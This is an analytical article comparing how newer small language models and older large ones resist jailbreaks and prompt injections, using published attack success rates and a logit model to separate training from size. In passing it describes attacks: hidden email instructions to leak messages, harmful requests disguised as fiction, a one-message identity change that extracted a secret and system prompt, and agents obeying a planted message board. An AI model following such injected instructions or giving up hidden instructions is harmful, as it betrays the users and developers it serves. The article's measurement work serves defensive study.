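# Newer Small Models Against Older Large Models in Jailbreak Resistance

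## How comparing models from one developer can separate training from size

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell large language models in several sizes and replace them every few months. They train the models to refuse certain requests and to ignore instructions from strangers, and attackers look for wording that gets around this training. A model's robustness is how well it holds up against such attacks. The largest model is often the most robust, but sometimes a developer's new small model does better than the larger one it was selling a few months earlier. In those cases, either the newer training made the difference, or size never gave much protection, or both.

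Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, is a good specimen. Sonnet is Anthropic's middle class of model, cheaper than its Opus class. Anthropic tested how Sonnet 5 coped with malicious instructions planted in web pages that it read while operating a browser. The attacks worked in 0.93% of attempts. Against Claude Opus 4.8, older and from the larger class, they worked in 31.5%. The test had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, and these figures come from runs without the extra filters that Anthropic puts around its products, so the difference lies in the models. (With the filters on, no attack got through to Sonnet 5 and only 0.08% got through to Opus 4.8.)

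The gap is much smaller elsewhere. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, its published report on pre-release tests of the model, includes results from a benchmark it built with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and others. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.9% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In a week-long contest with prizes, 0.19% of attacks succeeded against each. So the smaller model did much better on one test and about equally well on two others, and even the near-equal results need explaining if larger size protects a model.

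### What the tests count

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to give help that it was trained to refuse. For example, a user whose request for malware is refused might try again by presenting it as fiction. In a prompt injection, the instructions are in material that the model reads while working, and the attacker is usually someone other than the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email that a model has to summarise, which contains a hidden instruction to send recent internal messages to an outsider. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between direct attacks, which reach the model as if from its user, and indirect attacks, which arrive inside a website, document or tool description.

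Resisting a jailbreak requires a model to refuse the person it is working for, while resisting an injection requires it to recognize that a piece of text is not a request from that person. The browser result above measures resistance to injection, not to jailbreaks. Anthropic found the reverse order on openly malicious coding requests that involved no trick, with Opus 4.8 refusing 95.24% of them and Sonnet 5 refusing 92.37%.

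The usual measure for both kinds of attack is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that get the forbidden result. Lower is better. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) count only requests that the model refused before the attack. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests when someone asks plainly, and 60 when an attacker adds a jailbreak. The attack reversed 20 of the 80 refusals, so its success rate is 25%. Counting every harmful answer would give 40%, but the model would have given half of those answers without the attack.

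The number of attempts matters at least as much. With k attempts, the rate becomes the chance that at least one of them works. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an older Claude model's rate on an injection benchmark was 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the rate within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which for p = 4.7% gives 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred. The measured rates grow more slowly, presumably because some targets fail within a few attempts while others resist almost every attack. So nobody can reliably convert a rate at one k into a rate at another, and a comparison between two models has to use the same k for both.

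Some tests also report the share of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded, which can be much higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. In a coding test with 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, attacks on Opus 4.8 without its reasoning step succeeded in 17.44% of attempts, but at least once in 38 scenarios.

These numbers mean little without a check on over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would have a perfect jailbreak score. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's newest small model, wrongly refused 0.82% of harmless requests, down from 3.05% for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5. A tendency to refuse everything therefore does not explain Haiku 5.5's safety scores. Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious coding requests than the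 older Sonnet 4.6 (92.37% against 76.60%), but it also helped with fewer of the permitted ones (91.55% against 97.33%), so some of its extra safety came from being less useful.

### Size, tier and generation

The usual measure of a model's size is its parameter count, the number of trained weights. The Pythia models, which Howe and colleagues used, range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia is an open-weight family, so anyone can download the weights and check these counts. Commercial developers mostly keep their counts secret, so outsiders use the size tier instead, the product class in which a model is sold. Anthropic's main tiers, from small to large, are Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

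A generation is a set of models that one developer trains with much of the same data and methods and releases in the same period. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which came out about a month apart, belong to one generation. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 belong roughly to the previous one.

A model's tier is only a stand-in for its size, because a developer can change the size of the models in a tier. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, noted that Haiku 5.5 costs a tenth of what Haiku 4.5 did per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. That could reflect a smaller model, more efficient hardware or a lower profit margin, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

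### Releases as natural experiments

A natural experiment compares groups that differ in a treatment the researcher did not assign, but in little else. The textbook case is John Snow's work on cholera in London in the 1850s. Two companies piped water to houses on the same streets, so comparing their customers was nearly as good as if Snow had assigned each house to a company himself. One company had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage, and its customers died of cholera far less often.

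Model releases allow a similar but looser comparison. Sonnet 5 replaces Sonnet 4.6 in the same tier but has different training. Anthropic also sells Sonnet 5 alongside Opus 5, which differs in size but has roughly the same training. Outsiders can give all of these models the same test. But nothing here resembles random assignment, because Anthropic chooses what to change between releases and deliberately works to improve the results it publishes.

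Comparing models from one developer removes several confounding factors. Usage policies differ between companies, so a request that one forbids may be allowed by another. Anthropic (2026) applies one usage policy to Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, and describes the aim of their later training in the same words, as behaviour in line with the values in "Claude's constitution". Test conditions are also easier to match. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, but it could reach other companies' models only through their public services, which may include them. A rival's score could therefore reflect a filter as much as the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it had been a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so the test included some already known to work on it.

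The same problem can occur within a single developer's line. Sonnet 4.6 was another target in that competition, and the automated attacker in the coding test mentioned above had trained against it. Anthropic says its score there, 12.71% against 0.31% for Sonnet 5, is therefore not directly comparable. Attacks developed on old models always bias the comparison in the same direction, making the old models look worse and the new ones better. Safeguards can also vary within a company. Haiku 5.5 has stricter cybersecurity restrictions than Haiku 4.5 and looser ones than Anthropic's other recent models, according to Pogorelec, so a fair test of the models has to leave such safeguards off.

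### The four-cell comparison

Two generations and two tiers make four models. Here are Anthropic's browser results for the four, all with reasoning switched on and without extra safeguards:

| | Smaller tier | Larger tier |
|---|---|---|
| Old generation | Sonnet 4.6: 50.7% | Opus 4.8: 31.5% |
| New generation | Sonnet 5: 0.93% | Opus 5: 3.70% |

Each column compares the same tier across generations, and both columns show a large fall. Each row compares tiers within a generation. The larger model was safer in the old generation but slightly less safe in the new one. The comparison that draws attention, between the new small model (0.93%) and the old large one (31.5%), runs along the diagonal. It changes both training and size, so it cannot by itself show which of them mattered.

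Other developers' results can look quite different. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic measured how often attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against the three tiers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The rate was 20.0% for Sol, the most capable, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. For Sol's predecessor, GPT-5.5, it was 20.8%. In this family, the rate differed much more between tiers than between generations, at least for the most capable models. The reservation about public services applies here, as it does to all the rivals' scores.

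It helps to write the four cells as a small model:

logit(p) = a + bG + cS + dGS

Here p is the attack success rate, G is 1 for a new model and 0 for an old one, and S is 1 for a large model and 0 for a small one. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). People use it for rates because a one-point change is proportionally larger near zero. A fall from 2% to 1% halves the attack success rate, while a fall from 51% to 50% hardly changes it. On the logit scale, the first change is about 0.70 and the second about 0.04.

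Filling in the zeros and ones gives each cell its value:

- old small: a
- old large: a + c
- new small: a + b
- new large: a + b + c + d

The coefficient b is the effect of the new generation on the small tier, c is the effect of size within the old generation, and d is how much the effect of size changes from the old generation to the new. Subtracting the old large model's attack success rate from the new small model's gives (a + b) − (a + c) = b − c, so the new small model has the lower rate when b − c is negative.

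There are two quite different ways to get there. The training may have improved, which makes b negative. Or larger models may have been easier to attack all along, which makes c positive, and then the small model wins without anyone having improved anything. Both cases in this table are invented, with d set to zero:

| | Invented case A: better training | Invented case B: size is a weakness |
|---|---|---|
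| Old small | 40% | 10% |
| Old large | 40% | 40% |
| New small | 10% | 10% |
| New large | 10% | 40% |
| b | −1.79 | 0 |
| c | 0 | +1.79 |
| b − c | −1.79 | −1.79 |

The odds are 2 to 3 at 40% and 1 to 9 at 10%, a sixfold difference, and the natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79. Comparing only the new small model with the old large one cannot distinguish the two cases, because both show 10% against 40%. The old small model's result does distinguish them. In case A it was as weak as the old large model, so something changed between generations, while in case B it was already as strong as the new small model.

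Case B can occur in practice. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia models of different sizes to sort spam from ordinary email, with no safety training, and then attacked them. The attack was more successful against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with 124 million. On a different task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. The sign of c therefore depends on the task and has to be estimated from data.

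The Claude browser results include all four rates needed, which give b = −4.70, c = −0.80 and d = +2.21. Since b − c = −3.89, the attacker's odds were about 49 times lower against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 4.8. The negative c means that the larger model was somewhat harder to attack in the old generation. Sonnet 5's smaller size was therefore a disadvantage, but the change between generations more than made up for it, which makes this an example of case A. With reasoning switched off, b is −4.48 and c is −1.42, so both keep their signs.

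A formula with four coefficients will always fit four cells perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the formula is right. It also fails when a cell is exactly 0%, because the logit of zero is undefined. The common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every cell. The estimate of d is less certain than the others. Opus 5 looks about four times as vulnerable as Sonnet 5 when measured by attempts, but the two are nearly level when measured by scenarios, with at least one success in 11 of the 129 scenarios for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5.

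The choice of models for the cells is a bigger worry. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 have different version numbers, so part of c, which is meant to measure the effect of size, may come from a few months of extra training. Anthropic also had another model with a 5 in its name, Claude Mythos 5, which was then its frontier model. On the browser test without safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time. If Mythos 5 replaced Opus 5 in the new large cell, the large tier would have barely improved. That makes it hard to treat "the new generation" as one training recipe that made every model robust, although the diagonal is unaffected because Mythos 5 is not on it.

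### What changes between generations

A negative b means that something about the newer models made them harder to attack, but it doesn't identify what, because at least four things tend to change together.

Each generation has more recent pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language. Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 for Opus 5. More recent text may well include public discussion of how people attacked earlier models, but it is unclear whether this helps a model much.

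Safety training is the obvious candidate, and it is what people usually mean by "better training". It includes examples of refusal, practice against attacks (adversarial training), and methods such as the instruction hierarchy, which teaches a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything in a document. Willison (2024) noted that GPT-4o mini, a small model, was the first in OpenAI's API trained with the instruction hierarchy. Anthropic says only that its recent models underwent "substantial post-training", which could include many methods. This training does not move every safety score in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but it refused malicious requests in agent tasks at the lowest rate of the models tested.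 Therefore, b has to be estimated separately for each kind of attack.

Models increasingly come with built-in reasoning, the working-out they write before they answer. Users cannot turn it off in Haiku 5.5, so no one outside Anthropic can test that model without it. Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning improved security across the 34 models they tested, while size did not correlate with security. In Anthropic's own tests of Opus 4.8, reasoning cut the attacker's success rate from 17.44% to 7.03% in the coding test but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser test. A four-cell comparison that mixes reasoning and non-reasoning models could therefore be wrong in either direction.

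The last ingredient is synthetic data, which makes training and size harder to separate. Developers now train small models partly on text written by other models, which can be larger. Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Haiku 5.5, without naming the models. Howe and colleagues found that robustness differed less between sizes in Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from China, than in Pythia. They attribute this partly to Qwen2.5's narrower range of sizes, but they also suspect the pretraining data, much of which larger models had generated. If they are right, a small model can pick up some of what a large one learned. The formula would count this entirely as b, a gain from training, even though it depended on building the large model first.

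## Small models from OpenAI and Google since GPT-4o mini

OpenAI released GPT-4o mini in July 2024, two months after the larger GPT-4o. Willison calculated that it cost 33 times less per input token and 25 times less per output token, so it was probably a much smaller model, although OpenAI has not published either model's parameter count. OpenAI trained GPT-4o mini, but not GPT-4o, to follow the instruction hierarchy. Two months left little time for other changes, so the models differ more in safety training than in age.

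OpenAI expected the method to help against jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, but it published no robustness scores for the new model, as The Decoder noted at the time. The first score came from Edoardo Debenedetti, who helped create the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, a model carries out everyday tasks with simulated tools, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions.

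Debenedetti found a 20% advantage for GPT-4o mini over GPT-4o, but it is unclear what the 20% refers to. The Decoder called it a 20 percent improvement in defence, while the security researcher Johann Rehberger wrote in Embrace The Red's *Breaking Instruction Hierarchy in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini* that the attack success rate was 20% lower. Neither gives the two models' attack success rates. If attacks had worked on GPT-4o half of the time, the rate for GPT-4o mini would be 30% after a fall of 20 percentage points, or 40% after a relative fall of 20%. The odds of a successful attack would be 2.3 times lower in the first case and 1.5 times lower in the second.

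On either reading, the small model did better than the large one, and the instruction hierarchy is the obvious explanation. Being confident of that would require running the same test on a small model from the same months without the hierarchy. A less capable model can score well on AgentDojo by failing at the attacker's task, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the model carries out that task.

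GPT-4o mini was still easy to break. Rehberger gave it a secret and told it never to share it. A single message made it take on a new identity and reveal the secret, and another extracted its full instructions. Other people were sharing jailbreaks within days of the release. Rehberger noticed that the effect of an attack faded sooner in a conversation than before, though repeating the attack brought it back. He also noted that the hierarchy ranks messages by their source, which doesn't obviously help when a developer pastes a stranger's document into their own message.

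### The joint evaluation of 2025

A year later, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer directly, and o3 and the smaller o4-mini, which reason first. OpenAI warned against treating the results as a strict comparison between companies, because it knew its own models better and had developed some of the prompts against particular models.

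The main jailbreak test was a version of StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways, for roughly 1,200 attempts. The score covers only the most harmful tenth of a model's responses, so it is much stricter than an average over all of them. A model that resisted 95 of every 100 attempts and gave fully harmful answers to the other five would score about 0.5, because half of its worst ten responses would be failures.

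On this test, o4-mini was about as robust as o3, and both were clearly better than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The automatic grader made many mistakes, especially when a model declined politely or redirected the user instead of refusing outright. After checking many responses by hand, OpenAI concluded that these mistakes explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 really were weaker, however. Some results also suggested that o4-mini was slightly less robust than o3. In one published example, a simple rewording got o4-mini to explain in detail how restaurants have deceived health inspectors, while the other reasoning models resisted.

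In another test, the model was instructed to act as a maths tutor and guide students without giving away answers. The attacks used ordinary persuasion, such as a plausible change of role or a claim of authority. Again o3 and o4-mini did very well, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did less well. Maths answers are harmless, so this test measures how well a model keeps to the developer's instructions under pressure. On a broader test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, however, o4-mini fell behind. The Claude models did best, followed closely by o3, with o4-mini and OpenAI's other models further back.

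o4-mini, a small model, beat the older and larger GPT-4o on both jailbreak tests. But the two models differ in reasoning as well as in age and size. Age looks like the weakest explanation, because GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in the same week as o4-mini, also did badly.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports similar jailbreak results for two generations of larger models, with and without reasoning. On disguised requests about non-violent crime, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 6.3% of the time and its non-reasoning successor, gpt-5-main, 6.6%. The rates for the reasoning models were 1.5% for o3 and 0.5% for its successor, gpt-5-thinking. On these requests, gpt-5-main was no improvement over GPT-4o, and it gave unsafe answers much more often than o3, the older reasoning model.

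The difference in jailbreak resistance between o4-mini and GPT-4o may come more from the training that accompanies reasoning than from the reasoning itself. OpenAI trains its reasoning models differently, which includes teaching them to follow its safety policies as they reason. Claude's reasoning can be switched off in the same model, and in one of the joint evaluation's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did better with it off. On the tutor test, Sonnet 4 without reasoning beat Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin, even though Sonnet is the smaller tier.

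o4-mini did worse in Anthropic's half of the exercise, which put the models in simulated scenarios, some of which involved people seeking harmful help. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 behaved most robustly, while the other three OpenAI models, including o4-mini, went along with harmful requests more often. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic found those three somewhat more concerning than either Claude model. o4-mini was therefore in the same group as the older large model it had just outperformed. The two results are compatible if o4-mini was good at recognizing tricks but more willing than o3 to help with harmful requests that didn't use any.

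### GPT-5 mini and nano

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with smaller versions called mini and nano. It describes gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, and gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. OpenAI had mostly trained earlier models either to help or to refuse, depending on the request. For GPT-5, it trained models to give as much help as they safely could and judged the safety of the answer, a method it calls safe-completions.

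The best comparison of a new small model with an old large one comes from biology. OpenAI used prompts from a campaign in which experienced red-teamers with relevant doctorates had tried to get dangerous information out of a model, along with a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. These are the shares of unsafe answers from the models alone, without outside filters:

| | o3 (old, large) | GPT-5 thinking (new, large) | GPT-5 thinking mini (new, small) |
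|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red-teamers' prompts | 17.1% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Prompts resembling real traffic | 10.1% | 4.3% | 3.2% |

The new small model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, was unsafe less than half as often as the old large model, o3, on both prompt sets. The result for o4-mini is missing, so b and c cannot be estimated separately, but the gap can be split into two steps using the new large model, gpt-5-thinking. On the expert prompts, the change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking is −0.88 on the logit scale, and the change from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-thinking-mini is −0.23. About four-fifths of the gap is therefore between the two large models, and smaller size cannot explain that part. The remaining fifth could be due to chance, which cannot be tested because OpenAI does not give the number of prompts.

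The card has no biology result for nano. OpenAI's main jailbreak table also leaves out all the small models, whose standard safety results are in an appendix.

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) allows a rough comparison on the tutor test. GPT-5 mini scored 0.97 with the tutoring rule in the developer's message, before the extra training described in the paper. In the earlier joint evaluation, GPT-4.1 scored a little above 0.75 and o3 above 0.98 with the rule in the same place. If the test stayed the same, GPT-5 mini was far ahead of GPT-4.1, an older non-reasoning model, and about level with o3, the older reasoning flagship. But it was prone to over-refusal, scoring only 0.79 on one of the two checks for it.

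### GPT-5.6 Luna

The GPT-5.6 family of July 2026 came in three tiers: Sol, the flagship, then Terra, then Luna. OpenAI tested all three on two sets of known prompt injections. One set targeted connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and the other used stronger attacks through search results and function calls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has results for earlier flagships on the same sets, given here as attack success rates:

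| | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 35.1% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.9% | 43.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% |

Connector attacks almost never worked on recent models, so only the second column is informative. In that column, Luna was about a third as vulnerable as GPT-5.4 and almost as robust as Sol. The middle tier did best, so robustness doesn't seem to simply increase with size. However, the table has no older small model. The new generation improved against prompt injections, but its jailbreak results were much less impressive. OpenAI discusses only Sol's jailbreak results, and found them about the same as GPT-5.5 Thinking's.

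One likely reason is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks. OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red's prompt injections, so the company used it to train GPT-5.6 adversarially. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that after this training, GPT-Red's attacks hidden in outside content succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna, the smallest tier, did best.

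That order reverses in Anthropic's results on the Gray Swan benchmark, where Luna was the most vulnerable of the three. The attacker's odds were about three times higher against Luna than against the older flagship, GPT-5.5. A plausible explanation is that all three GPT-5.6 models learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack, but the larger ones were better at extending that resistance to other kinds of attack. The safeguards may also have differed. OpenAI serves Sol and Terra with extra classifiers that can stop unsafe answers in sensitive domains, and its description of these classifiers does not include Luna. Anthropic accessed all of these models through public services, so the classifiers could have affected the scores, although they are not mainly meant to stop injections.

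A newer model is not always an improvement, even within one tier. The blogger thezvi noted in *GPT 5.5* that, at release, GPT-5.5 did slightly worse than GPT-5.4 on jailbreaks and scored 96.3% on connector injections, down from 99.8%. The GPT-5.6 system card lists GPT-5.5 at 100% on connectors. OpenAI uses recent snapshots of its older models for comparison, so it may have improved GPT-5.5 after release. An older model in a system card can therefore be an updated version, which would make the gain between generations look smaller.

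### GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI added GPT-6 Luna to its range in September 2026. It also put a new flagship, Astra, above Sol, so Sol is now a cheaper alternative to the top model. All three had the same types of data and training. OpenAI credits Astra's results partly to new robustness training, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the largest jailbreak gains of any release discussed so far. The figures below are attack success rates on a fixed set of adversarial prompts, without production safeguards:

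| | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 88.5% | 94.2% | 26.2% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 87.9% | 89.7% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 77.7% | 78.4% | 23.0% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 62.0% | 51.7% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 43.0% | 41.0% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

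The newest small model beats both older flagships in every row, often by more than 60 points. Much of that gap comes from how OpenAI made the test. Its attacker models, including GPT-Red, wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models, so high success rates against those models were to be expected. To guard against the new models having learned the attacks in training, OpenAI had an attacker that had supplied no training data write half of the prompts, but this doesn't make the test any fairer to the older models.

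Comparisons among the three GPT-6 models are more reliable. Astra did better than Luna in every category, and attacks on high-risk biology worked almost ten times as often against Luna. Among these similarly trained models, the larger ones were generally more robust, but Luna did better than GPT-6 Sol in cybersecurity by more than the margin of error.

OpenAI also tested Luna against attackers that could adapt to its answers over a conversation. These attackers were quite different from those used in training, so the results are better evidence that the robustness generalizes. Luna again improved on earlier models, but OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from refusing more requests in general, including harmless ones. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI says its GPT-6 models are less likely than their predecessors to refuse harmless requests. Both statements could be true of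 different kinds of requests, but the warning makes it hard to know how much of Luna's jailbreak score reflects better judgment.

None of these jailbreak figures include GPT-5.6 Luna, the old small model. Two other tests do cover all four cells. They measure whether a model answers safely when it gets risky requests, and OpenAI does not present them as jailbreak tests. The percentages are unsafe answers:

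| | Luna (smaller) | Flagship (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe biology requests, GPT-5.6 | 5.4% | Sol: 5.7% |
| Severe biology requests, GPT-6 | 1.5% | Astra: 0.2% |
| Cybersecurity chats, GPT-5.6 | 1.4% | Sol: 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity chats, GPT-6 | 4.9% | Astra: 3.0% |

For biology, b is −1.32 and c is +0.06. Size made almost no difference in the old generation, and the odds of an unsafe answer from GPT-6 Luna were about a quarter of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. That looks like a clear gain from training, but it came with a rise in the share of harmless biology requests that Luna wrongly refused, from 1.1% to 4.2%.

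For cybersecurity, c is again small, at +0.20, but b is +1.29. The new small model's odds of giving an unsafe answer were about three times those of the old large one, and the new flagship was also worse than the old one. OpenAI calls these regressions modest. It gives no over-refusal figures for cybersecurity, so it is unclear whether the GPT-6 models became more helpful in exchange. In both tests, the change between generations mattered far more than size had in the old generation, but it went in opposite directions.

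GPT-6 Luna also did well against prompt injection. OpenAI reports a substantial improvement over its predecessor, but the card's section on Luna gives no result for Gray Swan, the test on which GPT-5.6 Luna did so badly. In another experiment, an agent on a browsing task could find a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. In runs where the model found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the unauthorized action 52% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 11%, while GPT-6 Luna and Astra never did. Astra sometimes posted on the board without following the instructions, but Luna never tried to communicate there.

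### Google's Flash models

Google's small tier is Flash and its larger one is Pro. A comparison across two generations comes from a large red-teaming competition whose results later became a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. The Decoder reported how often a single attack from the competition worked on three Gemini models:

| | Flash (smaller) | Pro (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 58% | 45% |
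| Gemini 2.0 | 50% | no figure |

Here the new small model did slightly worse than the old large one. The newer Flash improved on its predecessor (b = −0.32), but moving up a tier within the old generation helped more (c = −0.52), so one generation of training made up for about 60% of the disadvantage of being small. One would expect this if training and size both helped modestly. The evidence is weak, though, because it rests on one attack that The Decoder picked as an example, and the rates are close enough that the three models could easily rank differently under another attack.

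## Anthropic's Haiku models against older Sonnet and Opus models

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, it was about as good at coding as Sonnet 4, a larger model released five months earlier, at a third of the cost, and it was better at some tasks, such as operating a computer. Their similar capabilities make Sonnet 4 a good model to compare it with on safety too, since a much less capable model might resist an attack only because it couldn't do what the attacker wanted.

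Anthropic's system card for Haiku 4.5 also covers Sonnet 4.5 (larger, same generation), Opus 4.1 (larger, slightly older) and Haiku 3.5 (the previous small model). It reports results separately for plain harmful requests, long conversations and prompt injection, and Haiku 4.5's ranking is not the same on all three.

### Plain harmful requests

In the card's first test, Anthropic sent each model single messages that clearly broke its usage policy, without using jailbreaks, and counted the harmless responses. It also sent harmless questions on sensitive subjects and counted the refusals.

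| | Harmless responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | 99.72% (± 0.20) | 4.26% (± 0.75) |
| Opus 4.1 | 98.76% (± 0.29) | 0.08% (± 0.09) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 99.38% (± 0.21) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 99.29% (± 0.22) | 0.02% (± 0.04) |

The scores in the first column are too close to the maximum to rank the models, since the order depends on a few hard requests. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ by nine harmful answers in 10,000. The models differed mostly on scientific topics such as biological and radiological weapons, where Haiku 4.5 sometimes assumed that the user was a student or researcher and gave a general outline with warnings, while Haiku 3.5 refused. Anthropic judged the outlines not nearly detailed enough to be dangerous. A test with fewer questions on these topics might have produced a different order.

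Opus 4.1 is the only model whose margin of error doesn't overlap with Haiku 4.5's, so the newer, smaller model was probably slightly safer on these requests. But both models almost always respond safely, and the 0.6-point gap between them is a poor guide to how well they would resist an attacker.

Haiku 3.5 had the best safety score, at least partly because it treated whole subjects as dangerous. It refused one in 23 harmless questions, including one from a parent about the warning signs of radicalisation. Given 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, Haiku 4.5 would produce 34 more harmful answers than Haiku 3.5 and 424 fewer needless refusals.

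Haiku 4.5 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Haiku 3.5 by default, but far more often when both were given safety instructions. The test used 49 requests, such as for help with malware. Without the instructions, the refusal rates were 70.00% for Haiku 3.5, 69.39% for Haiku 4.5 and 66.94% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic then added its standard safety instructions to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and to the tool that reads files. Haiku 4.5's refusal rate rose to 96.33% and Sonnet 4.5's to 96.73%, but Haiku 3.5's rose only to 77.14%. Haiku 3.5 also helped with fewer of the permitted requests, 59.27%, down from 81.97%.

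### Long conversations

The card's closest equivalent to a jailbreak test is a set of automated conversations of up to 15 turns, in which a simulated user works towards something harmful. Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any. In each model's worst area, the odds of failure were 1 to 3 for Haiku 3.5 and 1 to 19 for Haiku 4.5, about a sixfold difference. This is a rough estimate because the two models may have had different worst areas.

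Haiku 3.5 tended to keep treating a user's initial claim about their job as true, even after the questions stopped fitting it. Haiku 4.5 more often detected the mismatch. Haiku 3.5 did best on plain harmful requests but was the easier of the two to mislead over a conversation, which is a good reason not to use a plain-request score as a measure of jailbreak resistance.

Anthropic describes Haiku 4.5's results here as largely in line with Sonnet 4.5's. The small tier clearly improved, but the card gives no figures for Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1, so it doesn't show whether the new small model had overtaken the old large ones.

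### Prompt injection in four cells

Two of the card's injection tests have results for all the models needed for a four-cell comparison. The first used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to other software. The models worked with simulated email, Slack and shared documents, and the attacker's instructions were in the messages or files. In the second, the tool-use test, the models ran commands on a computer, and the instructions were in files, scripts or command output. An attack counted as successful if the model left its task to follow the malicious instructions. None of the models had extra filters.

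| Successful attacks | MCP | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 (old, small) | 4.5% | 8.4% |
| Sonnet 4 (old, large) | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 (new, small) | 7.5% | 6.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5 (new, large) | 8.0% | 4.0% |

Haiku 4.5 did better than the older and larger Sonnet 4 on both tests. Here are the coefficients, using the same formula as before:

| | MCP | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| b (new generation, small tier) | +0.54 | −0.26 |
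| c (larger size, old generation) | +0.73 | +0.12 |
| d (change in the effect of size) | −0.66 | −0.65 |
| b − c (new small against old large) | −0.19 | −0.38 |

On the MCP test, b is positive because Haiku 4.5 was easier to attack than Haiku 3.5, which had the best score of all four models. Haiku 4.5 still beat Sonnet 4, but only because Sonnet 4 was even further behind Haiku 3.5. This looks like the invented case B, in which the small model wins because the larger one was weak to begin with, so it is not evidence that newer training helped. On the tool-use test, b is negative and accounts for about two-thirds of the gap between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, so better training is a plausible explanation.

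The larger models improved more between generations than the smaller ones in both tests, which is why d is negative. On tool use, the attacker's odds of success were about 2.5 times lower against Sonnet 4.5 than against Sonnet 4, but only about 1.3 times lower against Haiku 4.5 than against Haiku 3.5.

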